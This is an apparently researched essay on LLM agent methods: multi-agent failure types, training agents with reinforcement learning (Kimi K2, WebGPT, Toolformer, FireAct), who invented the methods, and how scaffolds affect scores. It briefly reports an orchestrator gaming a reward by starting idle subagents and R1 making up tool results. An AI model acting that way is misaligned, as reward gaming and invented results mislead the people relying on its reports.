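*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examined transcripts from several frameworks, including ChatDev, MetaGPT and AG2, and sorted the problems into 14 types in three groups. Some came from the design of the system, such as agents that repeated steps or failed to stop when they should. Others came from poor coordination, as when one agent withheld information or ignored another's input. The third group involved checking, as when ChatDev's reviewers confirmed that a chess program compiled but not that it followed the rules of chess.

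CAMEL had already listed two of these problems, repetition and not knowing when to stop, in 2023. Better prompts and a different team structure raised ChatDev's success rate by at most about 15 percentage points, so clearer instructions weren't enough. However, the researchers didn't examine single agents doing the same tasks. A single agent can also ignore instructions or skip a check, so we can't tell from this work how many of the failures were due to having a team.

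*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team in 180 configurations, using the same tools and token budgets. A team with a central orchestrator did 80.9% better than the single agent on financial analysis, where agents could investigate different questions separately. Every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than the single agent on planning in a Minecraft-like crafting game, where each step depends on the last.

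The orchestrator also limited the damage from mistakes. By the researchers' measure, agents working independently amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for agents under an orchestrator. This is a good practical reason for the hierarchy that products adopted, whatever its origin.

On average, teams of agents stopped helping once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks. Models have improved much since these tests, which suggests that many tasks that once benefited from a team no longer need one. But people also give agents much larger jobs than they did in 2025, and a single agent may again solve fewer than 45% of those.

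### Cognition's objection

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published the best-known case against agent teams one day before Anthropic described its research system. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Walden Yan argued that every action contains unstated decisions. Suppose an orchestrator asks for a clone of the game Flappy Bird. One subagent draws a background in the style of Super Mario, and another makes a bird that doesn't match it. The orchestrator then has to combine the two, even though each subagent did its part reasonably well. Yan's remedy was to share the full history of the work, which is simplest with a single agent.

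The disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest. Anthropic itself wrote that teams suit tasks with "heavy parallelization" and that most coding offers less of it than research does. Harrison Chase of LangChain replied to both posts that reading is easier to divide than writing. Five agents can read different files without interfering with each other, but if they all edit, their choices may conflict. Several coding products can give each agent a separate copy of the project, which prevents agents from overwriting each other's files but doesn't make their designs compatible.

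Cognition's later work fits this distinction. In October 2025 it released SWE-grep, a pair of fast models for a subagent that searches a codebase and identifies the relevant files for the main agent. Mistral Vibe has the same division, and the only subagent available by default can explore a project but not change it.

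## How did agent methods enter model training?

A scaffold records everything an agent does, so it can also produce training data. A developer runs the agent on thousands of tasks, finds the runs that succeeded and trains the model to act that way more often. But training sometimes came before prompting methods. OpenAI trained a model to use a web browser in 2021, a year before the ReAct paper.

### From a bug report to a reward

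*Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, outlines how this works for software. Moonshot collected bug reports and code changes from GitHub and turned them into practice environments with automated tests. One bug might be, for example, that a calendar app puts events on the wrong day for users in New Zealand.

1. The training system opens a sandbox, an isolated workspace, with the code as it was before anyone fixed the bug. It gives the model the report.
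2. The model works in an agent loop. It searches for the code that converts time zones, edits a function, runs some tests and stops when it thinks the bug is gone.
3. The system runs its own tests on the result. If they pass, the attempt gets a reward of 1, and otherwise 0.
4. The system repeats this in fresh sandboxes until it has, say, eight attempts. Suppose two of them pass.
5. Training adjusts the weights so that what the model wrote in those two attempts becomes more likely, and what it wrote in the other six less likely. The tool results are only context, since the model didn't write them.
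6. The updated model moves on to other tasks.

For step 5, Kimi K2's training makes this quantity as small as it can:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(r_i-\bar{r}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i)}\right)^2$$

Here $K$ is the number of attempts, $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $y_i$, $\bar{r}$ is the average reward, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model before the update, and $\beta$ limits how far the update moves the model. If two of eight attempts pass, $\bar{r}$ is 0.25. If $\beta$ were 1, the update would push the probability of each successful attempt toward about 2.1 times its old value ($e^{0.75}$) and that of each failure toward about 0.78 times its old value ($e^{-0.25}$).

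Like STaR's reward for a correct answer, this also reinforces mistakes along the way, such as editing the wrong file and then undoing the edit.

This is much harder to set up than a prompt. Moonshot can run over 10,000 sandboxes at once, and it pauses very long attempts and resumes them in the next round so that they don't hold up the others.

### WebGPT, Toolformer and FireAct

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) gave GPT-3 a text-only browser. At each step the model received the question, part of a page and a summary of its progress, and output a command such as search, click, scroll or quote. GPT-3 had not been trained to use these commands, so the team first trained it on about 6,000 demonstrations by people using the same browser.

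People also made about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of the model's answers. The team used most of these to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score $s$ such that

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}.$$

If one answer scores a point higher than another, people should prefer it about 73% of the time. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and submitted the one with the highest score. People preferred its answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time.

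Reinforcement learning against the same scores helped less than picking the best of 64 answers. People preferred its answers to those of a model trained only on demonstrations 58% of the time, compared with 68% for the best of 64. Nakano and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the web is unpredictable, so it helps to visit many sites and judge the results afterward. They left reinforcement learning out of their main models.

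Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, needed only a handful of human-written examples for each tool. Their model, GPT-J, went through ordinary web text and inserted tool calls where they might help. If a sentence reported that 400 of 1,400 people had passed a test, the model could insert a calculator call just before the percentage. A program ran each call and kept it only if

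$$L_{\text{without}} - L_{\text{with}} \geq \tau_f,$$

where $L$ measures how badly the model predicts the words that follow, with or without the tool's result, and $\tau_f$ is a threshold. The team then fine-tuned the model on the text with the useful calls left in.

On ASDiv, a set of math word problems, Toolformer scored 40.4%. GPT-J scored 7.5% without this training, and GPT-3, which is about 25 times larger, scored 14.0%. Toolformer learned to make tool calls, which is only part of what an agent does. It couldn't use one tool's output as input for another, because the method generated every call separately.

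In *FireAct* (2023), Chen, Shu and colleagues, including ReAct's first author, Shunyu Yao, used the prompting methods to make training data. They had GPT-4 answer HotpotQA questions with a ReAct prompt and Google search, then fine-tuned smaller models on 500 of its successful transcripts. Llama-2-7B, a small open model, improved from 14.8% to 26.2%, and GPT-3.5 improved from 31.4% to 39.2%. GPT-4 with a ReAct prompt still scored higher, at 42.0%.

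The fine-tuned GPT-3.5 no longer needed worked examples in its prompt, which cut the time per question from 9.0 to 2.7 seconds. When the search tool returned nothing half the time, its score fell to 33.6%, while the prompted version's fell to 20.8%. Adding chain-of-thought transcripts to the training data raised GPT-3.5's score with a working search tool to 41.0%. Another experiment used transcripts with a simplified form of Reflexion, in which the model paused to reflect at the sixth and tenth rounds.

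The method needs enough good transcripts. *Towards Uncertainty-Aware Language Agent* (2024) used it to fine-tune an agent on 162 successful ChatGPT runs. The agent scored 27.8% on HotpotQA, below the score of about 32% from ReAct prompting.

### How Kimi K2 learned to use tools

Moonshot produced far more transcripts and simulated most of the environment in which its agents worked. It collected more than 3,000 real tools from GitHub and had models invent over 20,000 more, in fields from financial trading to robot control. It then created thousands of agents with different instructions and sets of tools, and wrote tasks for them with explicit criteria for success.

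In a typical run, one model played the user, another program simulated the tools' responses (including occasional failures), and the agent tried to complete the task. Another model checked the transcript against the criteria, and Moonshot kept only the successful runs. For coding tasks, Moonshot used real sandboxes and tests. The process produced tens of thousands of examples for fine-tuning, which came before the reinforcement learning described above.

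This is STaR's filter applied to whole agent runs. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* calls it rejection sampling and cites a 2022 paper on models that improve by training on their own reasoning. It credits ACEBench, a tool-use benchmark with its own method of generating data, as the inspiration for the pipeline, and says the pipeline also builds on other work on synthetic data, such as AgentInstruct and StableToolBench. These explicit credits show that published research influenced the training of a commercial model, but most of the credited papers are much less famous than those on planning methods. The report does not cite WebGPT, Toolformer, or FireAct, so FireAct's link to Kimi K2 is rated "same mechanism only".

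Alibaba released Tongyi DeepResearch, an open-weight model for web research, in September 2025. Its developers name ReAct as the basis for the model's cycle of thoughts, actions and observations.

Agent training seems to affect how much a model benefits from choosing its own steps. On SWE-bench Verified, Kimi K2 fixed 51.8% of bugs with Agentless, a fixed pipeline, and 65.8% when it could choose its own steps using a command line and an editor. Qwen3-235B, an older Alibaba model, fell from 39.4% with the fixed pipeline to 34.4% when it chose its own steps. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

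Later work has reduced the need for tools in making this data. *Unlocking Implicit Experience* (2026) describes a pipeline that turns ordinary text directly into multi-step tool-use transcripts, without a predefined set of tools. Like Toolformer, the pipeline starts from text not written for agents.

### Training an orchestrator

Moonshot's next major model learned to direct subagents. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes an "agent swarm" in which reinforcement learning trains only the orchestrator, while the subagents are fixed copies of earlier versions of the model. The team's final score doesn't show which agents did well, so training all of them together could reward bad work and punish good work.

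The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

$$r = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

The last part, $r_{\text{perf}}$, scores the final result. With this reward alone, the orchestrator tended to fall back on doing everything itself, so Moonshot added $r_{\text{parallel}}$, a reward for starting subagents. But the orchestrator could exploit that by starting many subagents with nothing useful to do, so $r_{\text{finish}}$ rewards subtasks that subagents complete. Moonshot gradually reduced the weights on these two added rewards, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, to zero, so that only the final result counted by the end.

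Moonshot also limited the number of "critical steps", which count the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest subagent in each group. If the orchestrator uses one step to start three subagents that need 10, 12 and 30 steps, that counts as 31 critical steps. Splitting the longest job between two subagents that need 15 steps each lowers the count to 16, although the subagents still take the same number of steps in total.

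The prompts set tasks that a single agent could hardly finish within its limits, such as downloading large numbers of files, but didn't instruct the model to work in parallel. On the Kimi website, Moonshot advertises up to 100 subagents "without predefined roles or hand-crafted workflows", whereas MetaGPT gives its agents fixed job titles.

The swarm scored 78.4% on BrowseComp, and a single agent scored 60.6%. But a single agent that could clear its history when its context filled up scored 74.9%, so most of the 17.8-point gain didn't require a swarm. The swarm's gain in speed is more impressive, as it reached a given level of quality 3 to 4.5 times as fast on WideSearch, a test of gathering many facts.

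*Kimi K2.5* cites two Anthropic posts about multi-agent systems, which cover the limits of a single agent and the use of subagents to manage context. It doesn't cite CAMEL or MetaGPT. Its orchestrator design and these citations together support "same mechanism plus a documented link", though the link is to another company's product.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, found no other company in its collection that had explicitly disclosed training an orchestrator this way. It found no public description of such training for Codex, which also runs agents in parallel. Moonshot has since raised the limit to 300 subagents with Kimi K2.6.

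### What closed companies have disclosed

OpenAI has confirmed the general approach for several products. When it launched deep research in February 2025, it said it had trained the model with reinforcement learning on browsing tasks, using the methods behind o1. That May, it said it had trained the first model for its Codex cloud agent in a similar way on real coding tasks, and that the model had learned to run tests until they passed. It later went further and said it had trained GPT-5-Codex for a particular scaffold, the agent inside Codex CLI.

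Cursor, which makes a code editor, released a model called Composer in October 2025. During reinforcement learning, Composer could call the same tools as Cursor's own agent. In August 2025, Anthropic changed its consumer terms so that it can train on coding sessions, including those in Claude Code, from users who allow it.

None of these companies has published its training transcripts or the full rules for scoring them. A model could have started from human demonstrations, as WebGPT did, or from ReAct-style runs by an older model, as in FireAct. It could also have learned mostly by trial and error.

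### Do reasoning models still gain from ReAct and Reflexion?

Zhou, Tie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios*, tested ReAct prompts with and without the written thoughts. The table shows how many of 55 tasks each model solved, first with thoughts and then without. The last two are reasoning models.

| Model | ALFWorld | WebShop | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
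| Llama 3.1 70B | 46 → 42 | 39 → 43 | 15 → 17 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 52 → 46 | 39 → 48 | 17 → 18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 → 44 | 43 → 39 | 24 → 22 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49 → 52 | 42 → 49 | 17 → 24 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better on all three benchmarks without prompted thoughts, as we would expect if its built-in reasoning had made them redundant. R1 did worse without them on all three, but by only two to four tasks each, which could be chance. The results don't support a general rule that reasoning models no longer need ReAct's thoughts.

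The reasoning models R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet depended less on worked examples than GPT-4o did. Without examples, GPT-4o's score on ALFWorld fell from 49 tasks to 3, while R1's fell from 46 to 35 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 49 to 39.

Across the three benchmarks, R1 still solved 24 more tasks with Reflexion than with ReAct alone, and GPT-4o solved 17 more. Zhou and colleagues conclude that reasoning models generally gain less from Reflexion, but in these results R1, the reasoning model, gained more than GPT-4o. The written reflections may not have caused either gain, because Reflexion also gave the agents up to five rounds with feedback and the study did not compare it with plain retries.

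Reasoning training alone can also make a model a worse agent. On a test of calling tools with the right inputs, R1 scored 16%, compared with 86% for Llama 3.1. R1 often made up a tool's result instead of waiting for the real one. DeepSeek had trained R1 to think but not to use tools, and training on real agent runs should correct this kind of error. All these models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their results are weak evidence about models that have since had such training.

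### Does training make scaffolds obsolete?

If models learn to plan, use tools and delegate, they should need less scaffolding. The best evidence for this view is mini-swe-agent, which has roughly 100 lines of code and performs about as well as far larger agents.

Production scaffolds have kept growing anyway. Barbaste and colleagues counted 43 tools in Claude Code. Codex has rules about which commands may run, a second model that reviews approval requests, and sandboxes for three operating systems. Barbaste and colleagues argue that the extra code in large products mostly serves purposes other than completing tasks, such as safety, error recovery and cost control.

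Training can make a model less likely to delete the wrong folder, but it can't fully replace a permission check, which still works when the model makes a mistake. A model also can't learn in advance which files a particular company wants to keep private. Training is most likely to replace the parts of an agent that tell the model how to think, such as ReAct's worked examples and Anthropic's "think" tool.

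Moonshot's experience also suggests that training and scaffolds can develop together. The company reports that Kimi K2 builds complete software projects more successfully inside an agentic coding framework than from a single prompt. Once Kimi K2.5 had learned to delegate, it needed software that could start a hundred subagents, run them in parallel and return their results.

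## Who invented the influential methods?

Universities and companies both invented them, mostly in joint papers. Of the 24 methods in the table below, 16 had at least one author at a company. But only six had a company employee as first author, and only three had no university author.

### Choosing the papers

Two surveys, *A Survey on Large Language Model based Autonomous Agents* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) and *Understanding the planning of LLM agents* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), reviewed the early literature on agents. A method qualified for the table if both surveys named it, or if either source-code study (Barbaste and colleagues or Rombaut) did. Dozens of papers qualify. The table includes 19 of the best known and leaves out benchmarks, complete products and minor variants. It also includes five that don't qualify but matter to the history: scratchpads, WebGPT, STaR, CAMEL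 and Voyager.

This selection involves judgement and has two biases. Both source-code studies cover coding agents, so methods for software are overrepresented. More importantly, nobody can cite a method that a company kept secret, so the table shows who published first.

The first author's affiliation comes first in each row. Students count as university authors, even if they did the work at a company.

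| Family | Method | Date | Affiliations | Authors at companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Scratchpads | Dec 2021 | MIT, Google | Some |
| Reasoning | Chain-of-thought | Jan 2022 | Google | All |
| Reasoning | Self-consistency | Mar 2022 | Google | All |
| Reasoning | STaR | Mar 2022 | Stanford, Google | Some |
| Reasoning | "Let's think step by step" | May 2022 | Tokyo, Google | Some |
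| Reasoning | Plan-and-Solve | May 2023 | Singapore Management University, other universities | None |
| Loops and tools | WebGPT | Dec 2021 | OpenAI | All |
| Loops and tools | ReAct | Oct 2022 | Princeton, Google | Some |
| Loops and tools | Toolformer | Feb 2023 | Meta, Pompeu Fabra | First author and others |
| Loops and tools | Reflexion | Mar 2023 | Northeastern, MIT, Princeton | None |
| Loops and tools | Self-Refine | Mar 2023 | Carnegie Mellon, other universities, Allen Institute for AI, NVIDIA, Google | Some |
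| Loops and tools | Self-Debugging | Apr 2023 | Google, UC Berkeley | First author and others |
| Loops and tools | CodeAct | Feb 2024 | Illinois, Apple | Some |
| Loops and tools | AutoCodeRover | Apr 2024 | National University of Singapore | None |
| Loops and tools | SWE-agent | May 2024 | Princeton | None |
| Loops and tools | Agentless | Jul 2024 | Illinois | None |
| Search | Tree of Thoughts | May 2023 | Princeton, Google | Some |
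| Search | RAP | May 2023 | UC San Diego, other universities | None |
| Search | LATS | Oct 2023 | Illinois | None |
| Skills | Voyager | May 2023 | Caltech, NVIDIA, other universities | Some |
| Agent teams | CAMEL | Mar 2023 | KAUST | None |
| Agent teams | ChatDev | Jul 2023 | Tsinghua, other universities, Modelbest | Some |
| Agent teams | MetaGPT | Aug 2023 | DeepWisdom, several universities | First author and others |
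| Agent teams | AutoGen | Aug 2023 | Penn State, other universities, Microsoft | Some |

### Three ways to count

| Family | Methods | Any author at a company | First author at a company | All authors at companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 6 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Loops and tools | 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Search | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Skills | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent teams | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 24 | 16 (67%) | 6 (25%) | 3 (13%) |

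Both industry and universities can claim credit for most of the 24 papers, because 13 are joint work. Industry had an author on two-thirds of the papers, and universities had one on 21. Without the five added papers, the industry shares are similar, at 63%, 26% and 11%.

Companies had the largest role in developing methods for reasoning and agent teams, and universities had the largest role in search. But the table includes only three papers on search and one on skills, so the differences between families could easily be due to which papers it includes.

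Whether ReAct counts as a company or university paper depends on the counting rule. Five of its seven authors worked at Google, and the main experiments used PaLM, which outsiders couldn't run at the time. But the first author, Shunyu Yao, was a Princeton student on a Google internship, so ReAct counts as a university paper under the first-author rule. The scratchpad paper is an even clearer case, because its first author, Maxwell Nye, was an MIT student who did the work mainly while visiting Google, and every other author was at Google. Voyager's first author, Guanzhi Wang, was a Caltech student interning at NVIDIA. If these three count as company researchers, the number of papers with a company first author rises from six to nine, or 38%.

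Affiliations can also overstate industry's role. Kojima and colleagues list Machel Reid under Google, with a footnote that Reid did the work at the University of Tokyo. The paper had another Google author, so its place in the count doesn't change. ChatDev counts as partly industrial because of Modelbest, a start-up that grew out of Tsinghua's research.

Counting only first authors probably understates companies' role in these joint papers, because interns often use their employer's models and computers and work with its senior staff. Counting any author overstates that role when one employee joins a large university team. Joint work is better credited to both institutions, such as Princeton and Google for ReAct.

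Some of the 24 papers in the table also share authors, so they aren't all independent inventions. According to the publication list on Princeton University's website, Yao co-wrote ReAct, Reflexion and Tree of Thoughts with Karthik Narasimhan, a Princeton professor. Both also worked on SWE-agent, so they contributed to four of the 24 papers.

### Did company methods reach products more often?

Seven of the methods have a documented influence (one of the top two grades of evidence) on a commercial agent, its model or a supported agent framework. They are chain-of-thought and "Let's think step by step" (DeepSeek-R1), ReAct (Gemini CLI), AutoGen (Microsoft's Agent Framework), CodeAct (OpenHands), SWE-agent (Anthropic's guide for developers) and WebGPT (ChatGPT's browsing plugin). OpenAI named WebGPT as a motivation when it announced the plugin in March 2023.

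| | Documented influence (7 methods) | No documented influence (17 methods) |
|---|---|---|
| Any author at a company | 6 (86%) | 10 (59%) |
| First author at a company | 2 (29%) | 4 (24%) |
| All authors at companies | 2 (29%) | 1 (6%) |

Methods with company authors seem to have reached products more often, but seven cases are too few to establish that. By the first-author rule, there is almost no difference. The gap would also narrow, with any-author shares of 78% and 60%, if two borderline methods, MetaGPT and AutoCodeRover, counted as having reached products. DeepWisdom, the company behind MetaGPT, sells its own multi-agent product, and Rombaut lists both the software company SonarSource and the National University of Singapore as the origin of AutoCodeRover.

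The comparison also favours companies because their influence is easier to document. For ReAct, WebGPT and AutoGen, the company that credits the method employed some of the paper's authors. Engineers know where a colleague's idea came from and have a reason to mention it, while a university group may never learn that a company used its work.

### Where the authors went

Yao joined OpenAI in 2024. Yu (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI researcher makes first public appearance since joining Tencent*, describes Yao as a core researcher there who worked on agents. A less authoritative profile, Tech Buzz China's *YAO Shunyu (姚顺雨)* (2026), dates the job from June 2024 to September 2025 and says it involved Operator, which used a web browser for people, and deep research. Yao is now chief AI scientist at Tencent and, as Caixin Global (2026) reports, heads its departments for AI infrastructure and language models.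 (Another researcher whose name is also written Yao Shunyu in English worked at Anthropic and then Google DeepMind, and the two are easy to confuse.)

Jason Wei, the first author of the chain-of-thought paper, left Google for OpenAI in early 2023, contributed to o1 and moved to Meta in 2025. STaR's two lead authors, Eric Zelikman and Yuhuai Wu, later worked at xAI, which Wu co-founded. Three of the scratchpad authors, Nye, David Luan and Augustus Odena, helped found Adept, a start-up that built agents for office software.

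Noah Shinn, Narasimhan and Yao, who co-wrote Reflexion, also wrote the τ-bench benchmark for Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents. Xingyao Wang, who led CodeAct, co-founded the company behind OpenHands. Chi Wang, who had led AutoGen at Microsoft, joined Google DeepMind. Others stayed in academic research. John Yang, SWE-agent's first author, went to Stanford for a PhD, and Qingyun Wu of AutoGen remained a professor at Penn State.

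### What a move can show

When a researcher who understands a method changes employers, they can pass on what the papers leave out. The move is much weaker evidence that they brought the published idea itself, because the new employer could already have read it. The chain-of-thought paper had been public for about a year when Wei joined OpenAI.

Dates sometimes show that a company didn't get a method by hiring the researcher who published it. OpenAI offered developers function calling in June 2023, about a year before Yao arrived, so Yao can't have introduced the company to models that call tools in a loop. Operator and deep research came out in early 2025, so Yao could have influenced them, but OpenAI didn't explain in either announcement which ideas came from whom.

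Yao took first-hand knowledge of ReAct, Reflexion and Tree of Thoughts to OpenAI, but of the three, only ReAct's kind of loop appears in Codex CLI's source code. Hiring an inventor evidently doesn't guarantee that the company will ship the method. Chi Wang's move is another example, since Barbaste and colleagues found no trace of AutoGen's code in Gemini CLI.

The direction of causation is also uncertain. A company that has already decided to build agents will try to hire people known for agent research, so a researcher's move there may result from the company's plans, even if the researcher goes on to improve the product.

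### Do the leading laboratories still publish?

Google and OpenAI publish less about their best methods than they did in 2022. The Washington Post reported in May 2023 that Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI research, had told staff that February to share papers only after the work had become a product. In its March 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, training data and training method, partly for competitive reasons. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its reviews of research papers and could delay strategically important ones on generative AI by six months.

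The table fits this account. All seven methods from 2021 and 2022 had company authors, as did eight of the 13 from 2023 but only one of the four from 2024. Google matters most here, with authors on nine of the 24 papers, none published after May 2023.

There are possible explanations besides secrecy. Chain-of-thought prompting helped only very large models, which few universities could run in early 2022. Once OpenAI sold access to GPT-4, any research group could build on a strong model, and Reflexion and LATS were both developed this way. The selection rule also contributes, because all four papers from 2024 are about coding agents, for which universities had their own popular benchmark, SWE-bench. Google was also still publishing after Dean's reported instruction, since Tree of Thoughts came out three months later.

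Some work is still public, including Codex CLI's code and the training reports from DeepSeek and Moonshot. But leading laboratories now rarely publish papers that describe a new method and test it on their best model, as Google did in 2022.

The record of 2022 and 2023 is therefore a poor guide to who invents agent methods now. Anthropic has no author on any of the 24 papers and OpenAI has authors only on WebGPT, although the two companies make Claude Code and Codex. They could have invented many methods in that time without publishing them. If the same count for 2026 showed universities far ahead, that might only mean that companies had mostly stopped publishing.

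## How much do these methods raise what an agent can do?

In 2023, the best available estimates were that several of these methods improved a model as much as training it with 5 to 20 times as much compute. With newer models, researchers who ran the same model in different scaffolds have found anything from no clear difference to a gap of 36 percentage points. Some of the largest gaps may come from scaffolds that hold the model back.

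### Compute-equivalent gain

It's hard to compare a ten-point gain on a math test with a ten-point gain in online shopping. Davidson and colleagues therefore converted such gains into training compute, the number of calculations that go into training a model. If a model trained with compute $C$ scores $P(C)$ without a method and $P_m(C)$ with it, the method's compute-equivalent gain is the $k$ for which

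$$P(kC) = P_m(C).$$

Suppose a model trained with $10^{24}$ calculations scores 40%, and a new prompt raises its score to 50%. If reaching 50% without the prompt would have taken $5 \times 10^{24}$ training calculations, then $k$ is 5.

With chain-of-thought prompting, for example, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM scored 29.9% on GSM8K, while the 540-billion-parameter PaLM scored 17.9% without it. Google trained both on the same amount of text, so the larger model took about nine times as much compute to train, and the gain is therefore more than 9. Most of the estimates are lower bounds like this one because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and could only use models that other papers had tested.

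Where the available models didn't allow such a comparison, they sometimes assumed that scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. Then

$$k = 10^{\Delta/s},$$

where $\Delta$ is the method's gain in points and $s$ is the number of points that ten times the compute would add. For LATS on HotpotQA, $\Delta$ was 39 and $s$ was 15, which gives about 400. But they had only two models from which to estimate $s$. If it had been 20, the answer would have been about 90.

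### The estimates from 2023

Davidson and colleagues sorted the methods into five kinds. The table gives examples of each, with costs relative to the original model.

| Kind | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time training cost | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | Over 20 on facts, math and dates, none on translation | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Tools | WebGPT | Over 13 on answering questions | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
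| Prompting | Chain-of-thought | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | About 10 times |
| Scaffolding | LATS | Over 10 on HumanEval | None | About 80 times |
| Choosing among answers | A second model picks the best of 100 | Over 26 on math problems | About 0.05% | About 200 times |
| Better training data | A model trains on coding puzzles it wrote and solved | Over 22 on coding | About 0.04% | Unchanged |

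In a summary of the paper, Davidson and colleagues wrote that some methods improve performance as much as increasing training compute 5 to 20 times would, for less than 1% of the cost. That figure includes only the computation for extra training, not staff or the higher cost of each answer, which was the main expense for LATS.

Several of the estimates are less reliable than the table suggests. The chain-of-thought figure is probably too high because Google had trained the largest PaLM on too little text for its size, which made it a weak baseline. Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains when they repeated the calculation with newer models. The WebGPT figure comes from a test in which using eight times as many human demonstrations helped more than using a model 13 times larger, not from a comparison of a model with and without a browser.

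GPT-3.5 with LATS beat plain GPT-4, and the LATS figure depends on a guess that GPT-4 took ten times as much compute as GPT-3.5. *AI Agents That Matter* later ran cost-matched tests in which a newer GPT-4 scored nine points higher than GPT-3.5 with LATS, so the same comparison would no longer show a gain of 10.

A high figure can also mean that extra training barely helps on the chosen benchmark. For one math benchmark, the straight-line formula put the combined gain from better training data and majority voting at 1.2 million, and Davidson and colleagues thought such results were implausible. Researchers also tend to pick benchmarks that suit their method. Gains can be narrow, too. Toolformer had a translation tool and still didn't translate noticeably better.

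Agents are especially hard to score this way. A bare model, whatever its size, can't browse the web or run code, so often no value of $k$ exists. Davidson and colleagues gave no estimate for Tree of Thoughts or Voyager.

They also did not know how the gains combine. Multiplying the figures for chain-of-thought, LATS and Toolformer would give 1,800, but they expected diminishing returns when several methods address the same task. In a follow-up for SaferAI, which works on AI risk assessment, Eli and Joel tried to estimate how these gains grow over time and concluded that the existing data was insufficient.

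All these figures describe models from 2023 or earlier. They are evidence that cheap methods could matter a great deal then, but they are not a reliable guide to the agents companies sell now.

### One model in several scaffolds

Davidson and colleagues suggested comparing agent designs on the same tasks, which avoids the need for a bare model as the baseline. Several groups have since made such comparisons.

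METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task, in working time for a skilled person, that the agent completes about half the time. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared those two products with METR's own general-purpose scaffolds. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* covers SWE-bench Verified. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 command-line tasks.

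*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) used questions that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The post *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* is about a benchmark in which agents rerun the code from scientific papers and answer questions about the results.

| Test | Model | Scaffolds | Difference between best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon (METR) | Claude Opus 4.5 | ReAct, Claude Code | Not significant |
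| Time horizon (METR) | GPT-5 | Triframe, Codex | Not significant |
| SWE-bench Verified (Epoch AI) | GPT-5 | Several | Up to 11% |
| SWE-bench Verified (Epoch AI) | Kimi K2 Thinking | Several | Up to 15% |
| GAIA, level 2 (Starace) | GPT-5.5 | Three | 6 points |
| GAIA, level 2 (Starace) | Claude Opus 4.7 | Three | 14 points, or 28 without runs affected by a software fault |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (Lin and colleagues) | GPT-5.4 | Seven | 30 points |
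| CORE-Bench Hard | Claude Opus 4.5 | CORE-Agent, Claude Code | 36 points |

METR's result is the most surprising, given how much work Anthropic and OpenAI have put into their products. When METR repeatedly resampled its data, Claude Code beat the simple ReAct loop in 50.7% of the samples, about what chance would give. Codex beat Triframe, the more elaborate of METR's scaffolds, in only 14.5%. Before each action, Triframe uses one model call to suggest a strategy, several others to propose actions, and others to rate the proposals.

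The products may have been at a disadvantage because people normally use them interactively, while METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended its work by offering to do more, though no user was there to reply. METR also ran Codex with GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, the version OpenAI trained for it. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its preliminary result, so a shortage of tokens probably wasn't the problem.

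CORE-Bench gave nearly the opposite result for the same Claude model. Each row of the table compares scaffolds, and each column compares models.

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Opus 4.5 also cost less to run with Claude Code ($87) than with CORE-Agent (at least $153), according to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *CORE-Bench Hard* page. After people corrected grading errors, the score with Claude Code rose from 78% to 95%. They checked only that agent's answers, so it is fairer to compare the original 78% with CORE-Agent's 42%. Each figure comes from a single run.

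The leaderboard team didn't know why Opus 4.5 gained so much, but suggested two possible reasons. Anthropic may have trained its newer models to work well with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models but hindered a stronger one. In the second case, much of the 36-point gap would come from CORE-Agent lowering the model's score rather than Claude Code raising it.

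*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports wider results from 21,730 agent runs on nine benchmarks. Scaffolds built for the task also did better here, beating the leaderboard's general scaffold in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard and 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. The general scaffold usually cost less. No scaffold was best for every model. On a web-browsing benchmark, Claude models did better with the BrowserUse scaffold and OpenAI's models with SeeAct.

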